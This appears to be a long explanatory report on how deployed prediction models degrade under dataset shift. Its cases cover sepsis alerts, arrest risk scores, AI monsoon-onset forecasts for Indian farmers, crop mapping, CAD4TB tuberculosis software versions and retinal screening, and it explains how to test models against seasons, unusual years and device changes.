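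This would happen to some extent even in a stable economy, because if an entrant submits five models of similar quality, chance largely decides which one scores best on a new sample. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence of drift. Models that relied on housing, education and employment often predicted a fall in poverty when it had risen. The World Bank team suggests this could happen when people keep their jobs but their real wages collapse, because a model that treats employment as a sign of welfare will not detect the deterioration.

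Averaging many such models would not remove the error, because they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The organisers also withheld the name of the country, so entrants, unlike a national statistics office, couldn't check their predictions against news of a recession or falling wages.

### Arrest predictions for a later generation

Social change can also make a model outdated without a crisis. Courts and probation services use risk scores to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such predictions carry over from one generation to the next. The researchers used the criminal histories of people who grew up in Chicago and predicted arrests between the ages of 17 and 24.

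Tools built on data from people born in the 1980s overpredicted arrests among those born in the mid-1990s by more than 50%. If a tool predicted that 150 people in the younger group would be arrested, fewer than 100 were. This happened with different types of model and sets of inputs, and in every racial group. The researchers call it *cohort bias*, where a cohort is a group of people born at about the same time.

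This overprediction is a loss of calibration, and it matters when a court acts on a fixed threshold. If the court detains everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and the model overpredicts risk by 50%, the court will detain people whose actual risk is only 20%.

A tool that predicts arrests up to the age of 24 can only learn from people who have already reached that age. When it scores a 17-year-old, its most recent complete examples are people at least seven years older, so the tool is already somewhat out of date on its first day. This delay is hard to avoid by retraining more often. A shorter prediction period would reduce the delay but change what the tool predicts.

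### Hospital models

Hospitals record outcomes continuously, so researchers can track a model's performance from year to year. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) used MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, to build sepsis models that imitate commercial products. The AUC of a neural network with the same inputs as Epic's sepsis model fell from 0.729 to 0.525 over a decade, leaving it barely better than chance. This was the most notable decline, and only some of the models got worse. Because the network was an imitation, the result doesn't establish how Epic's own product performed over time.

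Other models lose calibration instead. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, trained several types of model on a year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the following nine years. The AUC stayed stable throughout, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury, which a hospital monitoring only the AUC would have missed.

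The pandemic caused a much faster change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) compared the weeks before and after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. Total daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

The University of Michigan switched the model off in April 2020. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the false alerts to changes in the patients and in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. During the pandemic, many patients had a fever because of the virus, so a fever was weaker evidence of a bacterial infection than before.

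Some of the additional alerts were probably correct, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The rise in alerts therefore doesn't measure the loss of accuracy. But staff were already overstretched and had to respond to all the additional alerts, so the hospital could reasonably turn the model off before anyone had calculated a new AUC.

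Once a model is in use, its effects on care complicate later studies. If an alert leads a nurse to treat a patient early and the patient recovers, the records may show a false alarm, so a useful model can appear to get worse. Alerts also prompt tests, which can make a model look better than it is, as with Epic's revised model. Studies that apply a model to old records without showing anyone the scores avoid both effects, but they can't measure how staff respond to the model as it ages.

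Accuracy can also decline for some patients but not others. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days of surgery. They measured accuracy by race and sex in every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Gaps between groups changed over time and sometimes widened, which the researchers call *fairness drift*.

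Suppose a group makes up 10% of true cases, and the model's sensitivity for that group falls from 80% to 60%. If nothing changes for everyone else, overall sensitivity falls by only two points. A manager might not notice the drop, or might attribute it to chance. In the veterans' study, retraining on the whole population narrowed the gaps in some periods and widened them in others. A model that passed a fairness test before launch may need the same test again, including after each update.

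### Do 91% of models get worse?

People often say that 91% of AI models degrade over time. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which applied four types of model to 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs.

The 32 datasets covered flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, and temperature and humidity in the Swiss city of Basel. None of the models diagnosed a disease, assessed a household's poverty or made any other decision about a person.

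For each pair, the researchers simulated 20,000 launches on random dates. Each time, they trained a model on one year of data, left it unchanged and tested it at a random later date. They divided its mean squared error on the later data by its error at launch, so a ratio of 2 meant the error had doubled. They then plotted the ratio against the model's age.

They did not state how large or lasting an increase had to be for a pair to count as degraded. The effect of doubling the error depends on how much of the variation in the outcome a model explained at launch, which ranged from 70% to 90%. If the total variation stays the same, doubling the error would reduce 90% to 80%, which many users could accept, but it would reduce 70% to 40%.

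The choice of datasets also affects the result. Vela and colleagues excluded any with abrupt changes, because they wanted to know whether models get worse when nothing obvious has happened, so the 91% leaves out events like the pandemic. Some of the included series grew steadily, which certain models are known to handle badly. A random forest, for example, averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a stock price higher than any in that data. If the price keeps rising, its errors will grow, even if a simpler model could follow the trend.

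The 128 pairs are also not independent tests, since the same 32 datasets appear four times each and many are similar. If flight delays follow the same trends at several airports, models for those airports are likely to fail together. The study is good evidence that unattended models can get worse on data that look stable. It cannot show how likely a clinic's X-ray software or a ministry's poverty score is to do so, because the researchers did not sample such tools or test any that were in use.

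In the same experiments, a model of patient traffic and a model of the weather went several years with almost no increase in error, although the patient data drifted downwards and contained serious outliers. The weather model was a ridge regression, a simple linear method. A neural network trained and tested on the same weather data over the same periods worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply. In other pairings of model and dataset, the typical error stayed low but the worst errors grew.

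An office therefore can't tell from a model's inputs alone how long it will last. With several years of past data, the office can replay launches in the same way for each model it is considering, and compare how long the models last as well as how accurate they are at the start.

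## How can a model be tested against seasons and unusual years?

Replaying past launches works best when each year provides many outcomes. The monsoon arrives once a year, so each year provides only one test case per place, and six years of testing may not include a drought.

Adding regions to a test provides less information than adding the same number of independent results, because neighbouring regions share the same weather and a forecast that fails in one will often fail in the next. If results from m regions in the same year have a correlation of ρ, then n results carry about as much information about the average error as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, ten regions tested over six years give 60 results, but with a correlation of 0.5 these carry about as much information as 11 independent ones.

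A random split can hide the problem altogether. With daily weather records, 14 June may be in the test set while 13 and 15 June of the same year are in the training set. The model then only has to fill in a gap in a season it has already seen. The same happens with satellite images of one harvest or clinic records from one influenza season.

Developers can test a model against unusual years with *leave-one-year-out* testing, in which they train the model on every year except one, score it on the missing year, and repeat this for each year. Because the model can learn from years that came after the test year, this method cannot measure how its performance changes over time after training.

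### The benchmark behind India's monsoon forecasts

In 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers by text message. Farmers who sow at the first rain can lose the crop if a long dry spell follows. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI weather models and a leading physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) to help the ministry choose its models.

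India's best-known monsoon forecast gives the date when the rains reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. That date is a poor guide to when they arrive elsewhere, so the researchers began by defining *local onset* as the first day of the first five-day wet spell after 2 June with at least as much rain as a typical five-day wet spell in that place.

An older definition, designed for farming, also required that no ten-day dry spell follow within 30 days. To check that condition for an onset 15 days away, a model would have to predict rain 45 days ahead, which current models can't do reliably. The 2 June cut-off, the median date of the monsoon's arrival in Kerala since 1901, replaced this condition. It removed about 74% of false onsets, but it also ruled out any genuine onset in May.

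The team averaged rainfall over grid cells of four degrees of latitude by four of longitude, roughly 400 km across, because the models work at different resolutions. The analysis focused on the ten cells that cover the core monsoon zone. Each cell contains many districts, and rain may reach a particular farm well before or after the cell's official date. The researchers took the true dates from Indian rain gauges. Most of the AI models were trained on rainfall from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather with known errors in tropical rainfall, so testing them against ERA5 would have given them better scores for repeating those errors.

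They started a new forecast twice a week from early May until the rains came, as a live service would. Many benchmarks begin only a few days before a known event, so they can't detect false alarms that a model would raise weeks early.

The simplest measure was the average error in days. The *miss rate* was the share of onsets within the forecast window that a model failed to predict. The *false alarm rate* covered forecasts of an onset that did not come or came more than three days early or late (five days for forecasts 16–30 days ahead). A farmer without savings may care far more about false alarms than the average error.

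Some models give probabilities, which the team assessed with the *Brier score*. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A model that gives a 70% chance of onset in a certain period scores 0.09 if the rains arrive then and 0.49 if they don't. A related measure, the *ranked probability score*, penalises a forecast less for being one period out than three.

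The first baseline for scoring the models was the historical average onset date in each cell. A model's *skill* is its percentage improvement over the baseline.

Most of the AI models had trained on data from 1979 to about 2018, which left 2019–2024 as the main test period. India's rain gauge records are much older, so the researchers also ran the models on 1965–1978. This is practical because the same version of an AI model that will go live can produce forecasts for decades of past weather with little computing power. But weather records from before the satellite era are less accurate, so forecasts for those years start from poorer information.

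Up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors were about two days smaller than those of the historical average date. At 16–30 days, most did about as well as the average date or worse, though a few kept some skill for around three weeks. The models that gave probabilities were generally overconfident, because onset happened less often than they predicted. No model was best in every region and on every measure.

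The choice of years affected how good the models looked. When Masiwal and colleagues added 1965–1978, the models' skill appeared to rise, mainly because the error of the baseline, the historical average, was about a day larger over the longer period. Onset dates had been closer to normal since 2019. A test report should therefore give a model's error as well as its improvement on the baseline.

### Comparing forecasts with what farmers already know

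The historical average monsoon onset date is a weak baseline late in the season, because a farmer whose fields are still dry at the end of June already knows that the monsoon hasn't arrived. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) built a baseline that accounts for this.

For one region, the historical record gives a 9% chance of onset in the week after 26 June. That figure counts all years, including those when the rains had already come. If the region is still dry on 26 June, the chance is

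P(onset next week | no onset yet) = P(onset next week) / P(no onset yet)

which the researchers put at 42%. The two figures imply that the region is still dry on that date in about 21% of years.

This *evolving-expectations* baseline uses only past rainfall records and the fact that the rains haven't started. It still gave better probabilities than Google's NeuralGCM, one of the stronger AI models. At longer lead times, it did better on some measures even after the researchers corrected NeuralGCM's overconfidence. If the ministry had compared the AI models only with fixed average dates, it might have sent farmers forecasts worse than what the farmers already expected.

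The researchers responded by blending the baseline with NeuralGCM and AIFS, an AI model from ECMWF. They used a regression to estimate the probability that onset would come in each of the next four weeks, or later. The regression could give heavy weight to the AI models' rainfall forecasts for the coming week and more weight to the historical record for the fourth week. It could also give a predicted wet spell more weight at times of year when such spells usually mark the true onset, which partly made up for the models' inability to predict later dry spells. Fitting the regression to observed onset dates also corrected the overconfidence.

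In leave-one-year-out tests on 2000–2024, the blend's Brier score for forecasts one week ahead was about 15% better than the evolving-expectations baseline's and 25% better than the fixed historical record's. Its advantage shrank with lead time but held for forecasts up to four weeks ahead. In 1965–1978, the gains were smaller and held up to three weeks ahead.

Neither period was a completely clean test. Each held-out year was excluded from the regression, but the AI models in the blend had already trained on most of the years since 2000. The earlier period was outside their training data, but the team had used it to choose which models to include. Aitken and colleagues expect these biases to be small. The 2025 season was not used for training or model selection.

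### Two abnormal seasons

The monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May 2025, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks from 29 May. According to the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, whose researchers led the evaluation, the early start led most people to expect early rain in their own areas. The AI models predicted the pause. Masiwal and colleagues scored the two chosen models, before any blending, in the core monsoon zone:

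| Forecasts for 2025 | Historical average | AIFS | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, 1–15 days ahead | 6 days | 2.3 days | 2.5 days |
| Miss rate, 1–15 days ahead | 39% | 18.5% | 17% |
| False alarm rate, 1–15 days ahead | 17.5% | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Average error, 16–30 days ahead | 6 days | 6.8 days | 4.9 days |
| Miss rate, 16–30 days ahead | 17.6% | 23.9% | 11.8% |
| False alarm rate, 16–30 days ahead | 28.6% | 34% | 29.9% |

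Both models did far better than the average date over the first 15 days. At longer range, AIFS did worse than the average date on all three measures, and NeuralGCM did better on two.

The blended forecasts are stronger evidence because the team archived them publicly as it produced them. Their Brier score was about 20% better than that of the fixed historical record. The blend was about as accurate as in a typical year, but its skill relative to the historical record rose because that record was such a poor predictor.

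The 2025 test was also small. Only 28 grid cells, each two degrees across, received forecasts, and in seven of them the rains had already begun, by the agricultural definition, before the first message went out. The researchers left those seven out of the scores, which is a fair way to evaluate the model, but farmers there got no useful warning. The other 21 cells all had the same unusual weather, so they provide much less evidence than 21 independent tests would.

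Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (2026) reports that 31–52% of farmers surveyed in two states changed their planting decisions in response to the messages. This suggests that the forecasts gave them new information, and it also means that inaccurate forecasts would do more harm.

The 2026 season was abnormal in a different way, with rainfall 12% below normal by the end of September (Dayanidhi, 2026, *Monsoon 2026 report card*). It was an El Niño year, when warm water in the tropical Pacific tends to weaken the monsoon. The rains stalled for a week in June, when *India's monsoon has hit a pause* (Sangomla, 2026) put the rainfall deficit at 38% nationally and 62% in central India.

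By then the government had a new system, which Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) describes as providing weekly onset forecasts, up to four weeks ahead, for 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts). The India Meteorological Department (IMD) produces them by combining AI with physics-based models. The minister responsible gave their margin of error as about four days.

No evaluation of these forecasts for 2026 appears to be public yet, so it is unclear how well they worked in an El Niño year. The season's best-known error was in the separate forecast for Kerala. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that the IMD predicted the monsoon would arrive there on 26 May, but it came on 4 June. That was five days beyond the forecast's stated four-day margin (Deccan Chronicle, *Monsoon*, 2026). This error is weak evidence of how accurate the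 block forecasts were, because they predict a different event with a different method.

A single four-day margin is also hard to interpret for forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. NeuralGCM's average error in 2025 roughly doubled between the first and second fortnights of the forecast period. A useful evaluation of the block forecasts would report the error for each lead time, next to what farmers could have expected without the forecast.

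A short test can miss weak monsoons because they are rare. IANS's *IMD forecast of El Nino helped govt prepare for weak monsoon* (2026) quotes a parliamentary reply saying that there have been 16 El Niño years since 1950, seven of them with below-normal monsoon rainfall. Those seven are about one year in 11. If such years occur independently, a six-year test period has a 56% chance of including none of them.

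Testers can partly get around this by collecting known examples of the event that concerns them. *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction* (Gupta, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested the same seven models on *false onsets*, which are early wet spells followed by a long dry spell. It also replayed well-documented cases from earlier research. The models' yes-or-no predictions were good up to ten days ahead in some regions and weaker after that, and their high probabilities were again overconfident.

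### Crop maps from the wrong season

A model can also fail because its inputs come from the wrong part of the year, and testers may mistake this for a failure to work in a new region. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers tested a crop-mapping version of Prithvi-EO-2.0, a satellite-image model from NASA and IBM. Its developers had trained this version on about 5,000 samples from the United States. It uses three images of the same land, taken on different dates, to assign each 30-metre square to one of 13 classes, such as corn, winter wheat or forest.

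The researchers ran the model unchanged at 37 sites in 12 countries and compared its maps with existing regional crop maps. Average accuracy was 65% in the United States, 55% in South America, 46% in Canada and 40% in Europe. Crops grow on different calendars in different places, so some of the images may have shown them at the wrong stage. This could explain some of what looks like a loss of accuracy with distance from the training data.

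At eight sites, the team therefore gave the model two sets of images of the same place in the same year, one from the local growing season and one from outside it. Five of the eight show the range of results:

| Site | Accuracy in season | Accuracy off season | Confidence in season | Confidence off season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 84% | 36% | 85% | 76% |
| Urbana, Illinois | 76% | 10% | 78% | 57% |
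| Santa Maria, Brazil | 69% | 43% | 75% | 62% |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 43% | 19% | 62% | 61% |
| Thizy-les-Bourgs, France | 56% | 53% | 59% | 56% |

Accuracy fell at all eight sites, by an average of 27 percentage points. That is slightly more than the 24-point gap between the United States and Europe. The loss was smallest in France, where the off-season images were among the closest to the growing season. The model lost accuracy mostly on crops, which it tells apart by how they grow and ripen. It still recognised water, buildings and natural vegetation fairly well.

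Results from the eight sites show that poor image timing can reduce accuracy as much as distance can. Kolluru and colleagues conclude that timing causes much of the apparent decline between continents, but the results don't show that it explains most of the gap. Even with well-timed images, accuracy averaged 69% at the four US sites and 50% at the two European ones. Some of this 19-point gap may come from differences in how regional maps define crops, and six sites are too few to estimate it precisely.

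The model's confidence fell much less than its accuracy. In the off-season images, it mislabelled between 12% and 51% of each scene with at least 50% confidence. At Kearney, it labelled 39% of the scene "other" with an average confidence of 77%, and almost none of those labels were correct.

A different measure of uncertainty did better. The researchers ran the model 20 times on each set of images, randomly switching off a small part of it each time, and measured how widely the averaged predictions spread across the 13 classes. The spread increased off season at all eight sites. However, it was slightly higher at Dimmitt, Texas, in season than at Urbana off season, so users would need a separate reference value for each site. Checking the image dates against the local crop calendar is much simpler and would prevent the error.

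### Designing a seasonal test

Test data should cover at least one full cycle of whatever drives the service, such as 12 months for a clinic or the time from planting to harvest for a farm advisory service. Local seasons matter more than calendar months, since southern Brazil and Illinois have their growing seasons at different times of year. One cycle can reveal a season in which the model performs poorly, but it takes several to tell whether this happens every year or only happened in the year tested.

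Testers should then report each season separately. As with small groups of patients, a season with few cases barely affects overall sensitivity, so a model could miss half of a clinic's dry-season cases without anyone noticing. Label shift between seasons will also make the share of referrals that are correct rise and fall over the year.

*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software tool that divides records into batches by date, trains a simple model on each batch and tests it on the others. If a model trained on January data does well in other Januaries but badly in every July, the pattern is seasonal. If accuracy falls steadily as the batches get further apart in time, long-term change is the more likely cause. Because the tool trains its own models, an office still has to test a purchased product separately.

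Testers should include abnormal years in the test and choose them before seeing any results. They should hold out each of these years in full and report its results separately, because an average over 20 years can hide one disastrous season. If the records contain no drought or epidemic, the test report should say so, so that users know the model has not been tested in such conditions. The office can also save every live forecast on the day it goes out, then use those from the next abnormal season as a test that nobody can adjust afterwards.

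The last comparison is with what users would know without the model on the day of the forecast. A farmer in late June, for example, would know that the fields are still dry. A hospital could predict winter admissions from the same week in previous years, adjusted for how busy the past fortnight has been. If a model can't improve on that estimate, the hospital has little reason to use it, even if its forecasts are accurate.

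## What happens when the device or the software version changes?

A new X-ray machine can change the images a clinic's model receives, and a software update can change the scores given to the same images. If the clinic still sees the same kinds of patients, a check on their age, sex or rate of disease would show nothing unusual in either case.

### How a device affects the data

A device never records the body exactly. If z is the true state of a patient's lungs and d is the device with its settings, the model receives

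x = f(z, d) + noise

A new device changes f while z and the diagnosis stay the same. A low-resolution sensor blends small marks into the surrounding tissue. A lower exposure makes an X-ray grainier, and heavy compression discards fine detail to save storage space. The image also depends on how the operator takes it. Radiographers differ in whether they wait for the patient to take a full breath, and an eye photograph taken in a bright room is often darker because the pupil is smaller.

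A new device changes P(x|y), and it can also change P(y|x). For instance, a faint haze that suggested infection on the old machine may be normal on the new one. A new threshold restores the lost accuracy only if the patients' scores stay in the same order, as they did at clinic B in the earlier example.

A model can also learn to recognise the device instead of the disease. Suppose a developer collects 500 X-rays from a hospital, where 200 of the patients have TB, and 500 from a screening van, where 10 do. The hospital and the van use different machines. A model that distinguished only between the machines, giving every hospital image a high score and every van image a low one, would give high scores to 95% of the people with TB and 38% of the people without it. Its AUC would be (1 + 0.95 − 0.38) / 2, or about 0.79.

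A test on randomly held-out images from the same two machines would give the same result. In a clinic with only one machine, every patient would get the same score and the AUC would be 0.5. Real models usually combine clues about the device with signs of disease, so they lose only part of their accuracy. Developers can look for the problem by calculating the AUC separately for each machine, since differences between machines can't affect the result when all the images come from one.

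### Three versions of CAD4TB

Software updates can cause as much trouble as new equipment. In 2018 and 2019, a mobile programme in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, X-rayed 9,912 people and used version 5 of CAD4TB to score the images from 0 to 100. Laboratory tests found TB in 99 of the people. Researchers later scored the same X-rays with versions 6 and 7, so any difference in results came from the software, not the patients or the X-ray machine.

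| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Median score | 28 | 35 | 11 |
| Share sent for testing at a threshold of 40 | 27.0% | 45.9% | 10.3% |
| Share of TB cases missed at a threshold of 40 | 20.2% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Suitable threshold | 40 | 47 | 20 |

The suitable thresholds are those at which each version came closest to the sensitivity of a senior radiologist, who detected 80.8% of the cases.

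If the programme had switched from version 5 to version 7 and kept the threshold at 40, laboratory tests would have fallen from about 2,680 to 1,020, and missed cases would have risen from 20 to 33. With a threshold of 20, version 7 would have missed 20 cases, the same number as version 5 with a threshold of 40.

The mistake would have looked like a success in the programme's routine statistics. The share of tests that found TB would have more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%, and the laboratory's queue would have been shorter. The 13 additional people with undetected TB would not have appeared in any report, because nobody would have tested them. Upgrading from version 5 to version 6 would have caused the opposite problem, finding nine more cases but requiring 1,870 more tests.

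Version 7 was probably slightly better than version 5. The small differences in AUC could be due to chance, but when the researchers left out patients with only a trace of TB bacteria, the AUC was 0.86 for version 7 and 0.82 for version 5. The comparison may also be biased towards version 5, because the programme tested only people who had symptoms or scored at least 25 on that version. If version 5 gave someone with TB a score of 15 and version 7 would have caught them, they would usually be missing from the 99 known cases.

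A clinic can't convert old scores to new ones by adding or subtracting a fixed number, because the spread of scores differs between versions. The middle half of the scores ran from 22 to 41 in version 5, from 16 to 46 in version 6 and from 5 to 27 in version 7. Manufacturers don't tell users what they changed, so a clinic can't tell an update that only speeds up processing from one that changes the scores.

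### Does the X-ray machine need its own threshold?

*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, a 2025 comparison of versions 6 and 7, found a clearer improvement. It used 6,524 X-rays from Lesotho and South Africa, including 288 from people with TB. The AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87. At 90% sensitivity, specificity rose from about 54% to 65%, but the threshold needed to reach that sensitivity fell from 52 to about 21, so a clinic would have had to change its threshold to get these benefits.

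The researchers also calculated the threshold for 90% sensitivity on each of five X-ray systems:

| X-ray system | People with TB | Threshold, version 6 | Threshold, version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft Light | 69 | 53 | 28 |
| Fujifilm FDR Smart | 65 | 51 | 29 |
| Innomed, first system | 48 | 54 | 7 |
| Innomed, second system | 89 | 52 | 26 |
| Sedecal Dragon | 17 | 53 | 39 |

Version 7 seems far more sensitive to the machine than version 6, partly because the two versions' scores are scaled differently. Scores in version 6 were bunched together, so raising the threshold by six points, from 52 to 58, increased specificity by 15 percentage points. In version 7, a five-point rise increased specificity by only five percentage points. A three-point difference between machines therefore matters more in version 6 than it appears to.

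The thresholds are also imprecise. With 17 cases on the Sedecal system, a threshold that catches at least 90% of them can miss only one, so it depends on the second-lowest score. Differences in AUC between machines were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

The machines were also used on different groups. Health facilities used the Delft and Fujifilm systems to X-ray people with symptoms, while a national survey used the other three to X-ray its participants. All the South African patients were X-rayed with the Fujifilm system, and nobody in Lesotho was. The study is a good reason to check the threshold after changing machines, but a clinic shouldn't copy the numbers in the table.

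### Phones in underground mines

To separate the effects of a new device from those of a new user, testers need to change one at a time. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, which tested models that locate a person underground. Satellite navigation doesn't work in a mine, but a smartphone can measure how ore in the rock distorts the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each place. The signal is about as small as the phone's measurement error, so differences between phones matter a great deal.

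Two people walked through a historic silver mine in Germany with three phones in a handheld bracket. The models had to identify 95 classes, most of them a stretch of tunnel about 25 metres long combined with a walking direction. The score is the share of a model's predictions for each class that were correct, averaged over all classes. For each of the first three tests below, the researchers trained models with 112 combinations of settings and inputs. They returned to the mine 34 months later and tested the existing models without retraining them.

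| Test | What was new to the model | Median score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Nothing | 0.992 | 0.011 |
| Unseen device | The phone | 0.797 | 0.011 |
| Unseen person | The person and the phone | 0.532 | 0.011 |
| 34 months later | The person, a newer phone and the date | 0.343 (0.422 with the best inputs) | 0.024 |

The problem would have looked solved from the random split alone. The models scored so well on it partly because their inputs were overlapping windows of the signal, up to 14 seconds long, and two neighbouring windows could share more than 99% of their data. Many test examples were therefore near-copies of training examples.

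The last row covers only the 42 classes that people could still reach. Models with the best inputs, magnetic field strength along three axes, had scored 0.656 on the unseen person in the original test, so they lost 23 points in 34 months. Counting all 95 classes would have lowered the later score to 0.187 and made the loss look twice as large. Time alone may account for less than 23 points, because the phone was also new and the team had to reconstruct the positions of removed markers.

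The study also shows that extra information can lead a model to learn the wrong thing. When the researchers added the phone's tilt and direction to the three magnetic readings, the typical score rose by 17 points on random splits but fell by 9 points on unseen phones. In a second mine, it rose by 1 point on random splits and fell by 20 on unseen phones. A plausible explanation is that the way someone carries a phone helps to identify the walk or the walker, which is useful only if the same walk appears in both training and test data.

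Random splits were also a poor guide to which model to choose. Models that received only the total strength of the field failed throughout. Among the other models, the ranking on random splits had almost no relation to the ranking on unseen phones. The rankings on unseen phones and unseen people agreed closely.

Platte and colleagues had only two people in each mine and two walks in the final test, so the size of each drop may not apply elsewhere. They also trained one configuration 282 times on the same data. Most runs scored about 0.94, but eight scored about 0.70. A vendor that retrains a product without changing its design can release a worse version by chance. Test results for an earlier version, or for another training run of the same design, don't establish how well the new version works.

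### Eye screening in Thailand

Some software won't score images it classifies as too poor. A device problem then leads to extra referrals and delays, but measured accuracy may barely change. Google had this problem in Thailand with a system that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics and found that the system required better images than the clinics could always provide. According to the MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at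 another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

During the study, Google changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring every patient whose image was rejected (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This avoided some unnecessary journeys and required no change to the model.

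The system was accurate when specialists checked its results. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease in a test on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The clinics still referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease. A manager who saw only the accuracy figures would not have known how many patients needed another appointment.

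The camera seems to affect how many images are usable. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues, 2022) analysed 19,408 older images from Thailand's national screening programme. The share of ungradable images was 43% on a two-megapixel camera and 6% on a 12-megapixel one, but 22% on the camera with the highest resolution, 18 megapixels. On gradable images, the algorithm's sensitivity varied much less, from 90% to 99%. Each camera was used on different patients, and those with ungradable images were about eight years older on average, so the camera may not explain all of the difference in ungradable images.

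Later screening in India gave staff more chances to get a good photograph. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes 45 sites with three types of camera. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops to widen the pupils if none was usable. Specialists also graded a random sample of images about once a quarter. Among gradable images, the system detected 97.0% of severe cases.

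Image quality remained a problem. The software classed 20.9% of the sampled images as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the specialists. The developers had made the quality check strict to protect diagnostic accuracy. The sites referred patients whose images failed it. Among people over 60, about a third of images failed, so a clinic with older patients should expect more referrals from the same camera and software.

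A different product did much worse when both the camera and the operator changed. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested an algorithm developed on hospital images, which experts had taken with fixed cameras after widening the pupils. In the test, field workers in India went from house to house with handheld cameras and did not widen the pupils. Across 20,489 eyes, the algorithm correctly identified 63% of the eyes with disease that needed referral, and only 30% of the eyes it classed as having such disease actually had it. It may have classed some of the missed eyes as ungradable, in which case those patients could still have received a follow-up.

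Google and its partners now aim to provide six million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years. In that time, clinics will probably replace many of their cameras and install several versions of the software.

### Testing a new device or version

The safest way to make a change is to run the old and new systems side by side on the same cases. This is easy for software, because a clinic can score each image with both versions. Comparing machines is harder. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend photographing the same patients with each camera, but if the machines take X-rays, a second image adds a small dose of radiation. A clinic could instead assign patients to the old or new machine at random, which makes the two groups similar but requires more patients. Comparing last year's patients on the old machine with this year's on the new one would mix the effect of the machine with any change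 in the patients.

Staff can make the first comparison without laboratory results by plotting the two sets of scores, counting how many people each system places above the current threshold and checking how many images each one rejects. In KwaZulu-Natal, this would have immediately revealed the drop in referrals between versions 5 and 7.

Staff can then choose a provisional threshold that keeps the share of people referred the same as before. A quarter of version 7's scores were above 27, so a threshold just below that would have kept the number of laboratory tests about the same as with version 5. But keeping sensitivity the same required a threshold of 20. Matching the number of referrals avoids a sudden change in the laboratory's workload, but staff need true outcomes to check whether the new system finds as many cases.

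The clinic can collect those outcomes efficiently by referring anyone whom either system flags. People flagged by both count equally for both systems, so the difference comes entirely from the disagreements:

cases found by new − cases found by old = cases flagged only by new − cases flagged only by old

For example, suppose the old system alone flags 60 people and the new one alone flags 40. If the laboratory finds TB in one of the 60 and three of the 40, the new system has found two more cases with 20 fewer referrals. A difference of two cases could easily be due to chance, so the clinic should keep both systems running until it has found more cases. To estimate each system's sensitivity, it would also need to test a random sample of people whom neither system flagged.

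Once the clinic has enough results, it can reset the threshold based on the sensitivity it wants and the number of tests it can provide. If it keeps using two machines, it should check them separately, but give a machine its own threshold only if there are enough cases to support it. It should also avoid changing the machine and the software in the same week, because it would then be hard to tell which change caused a problem.

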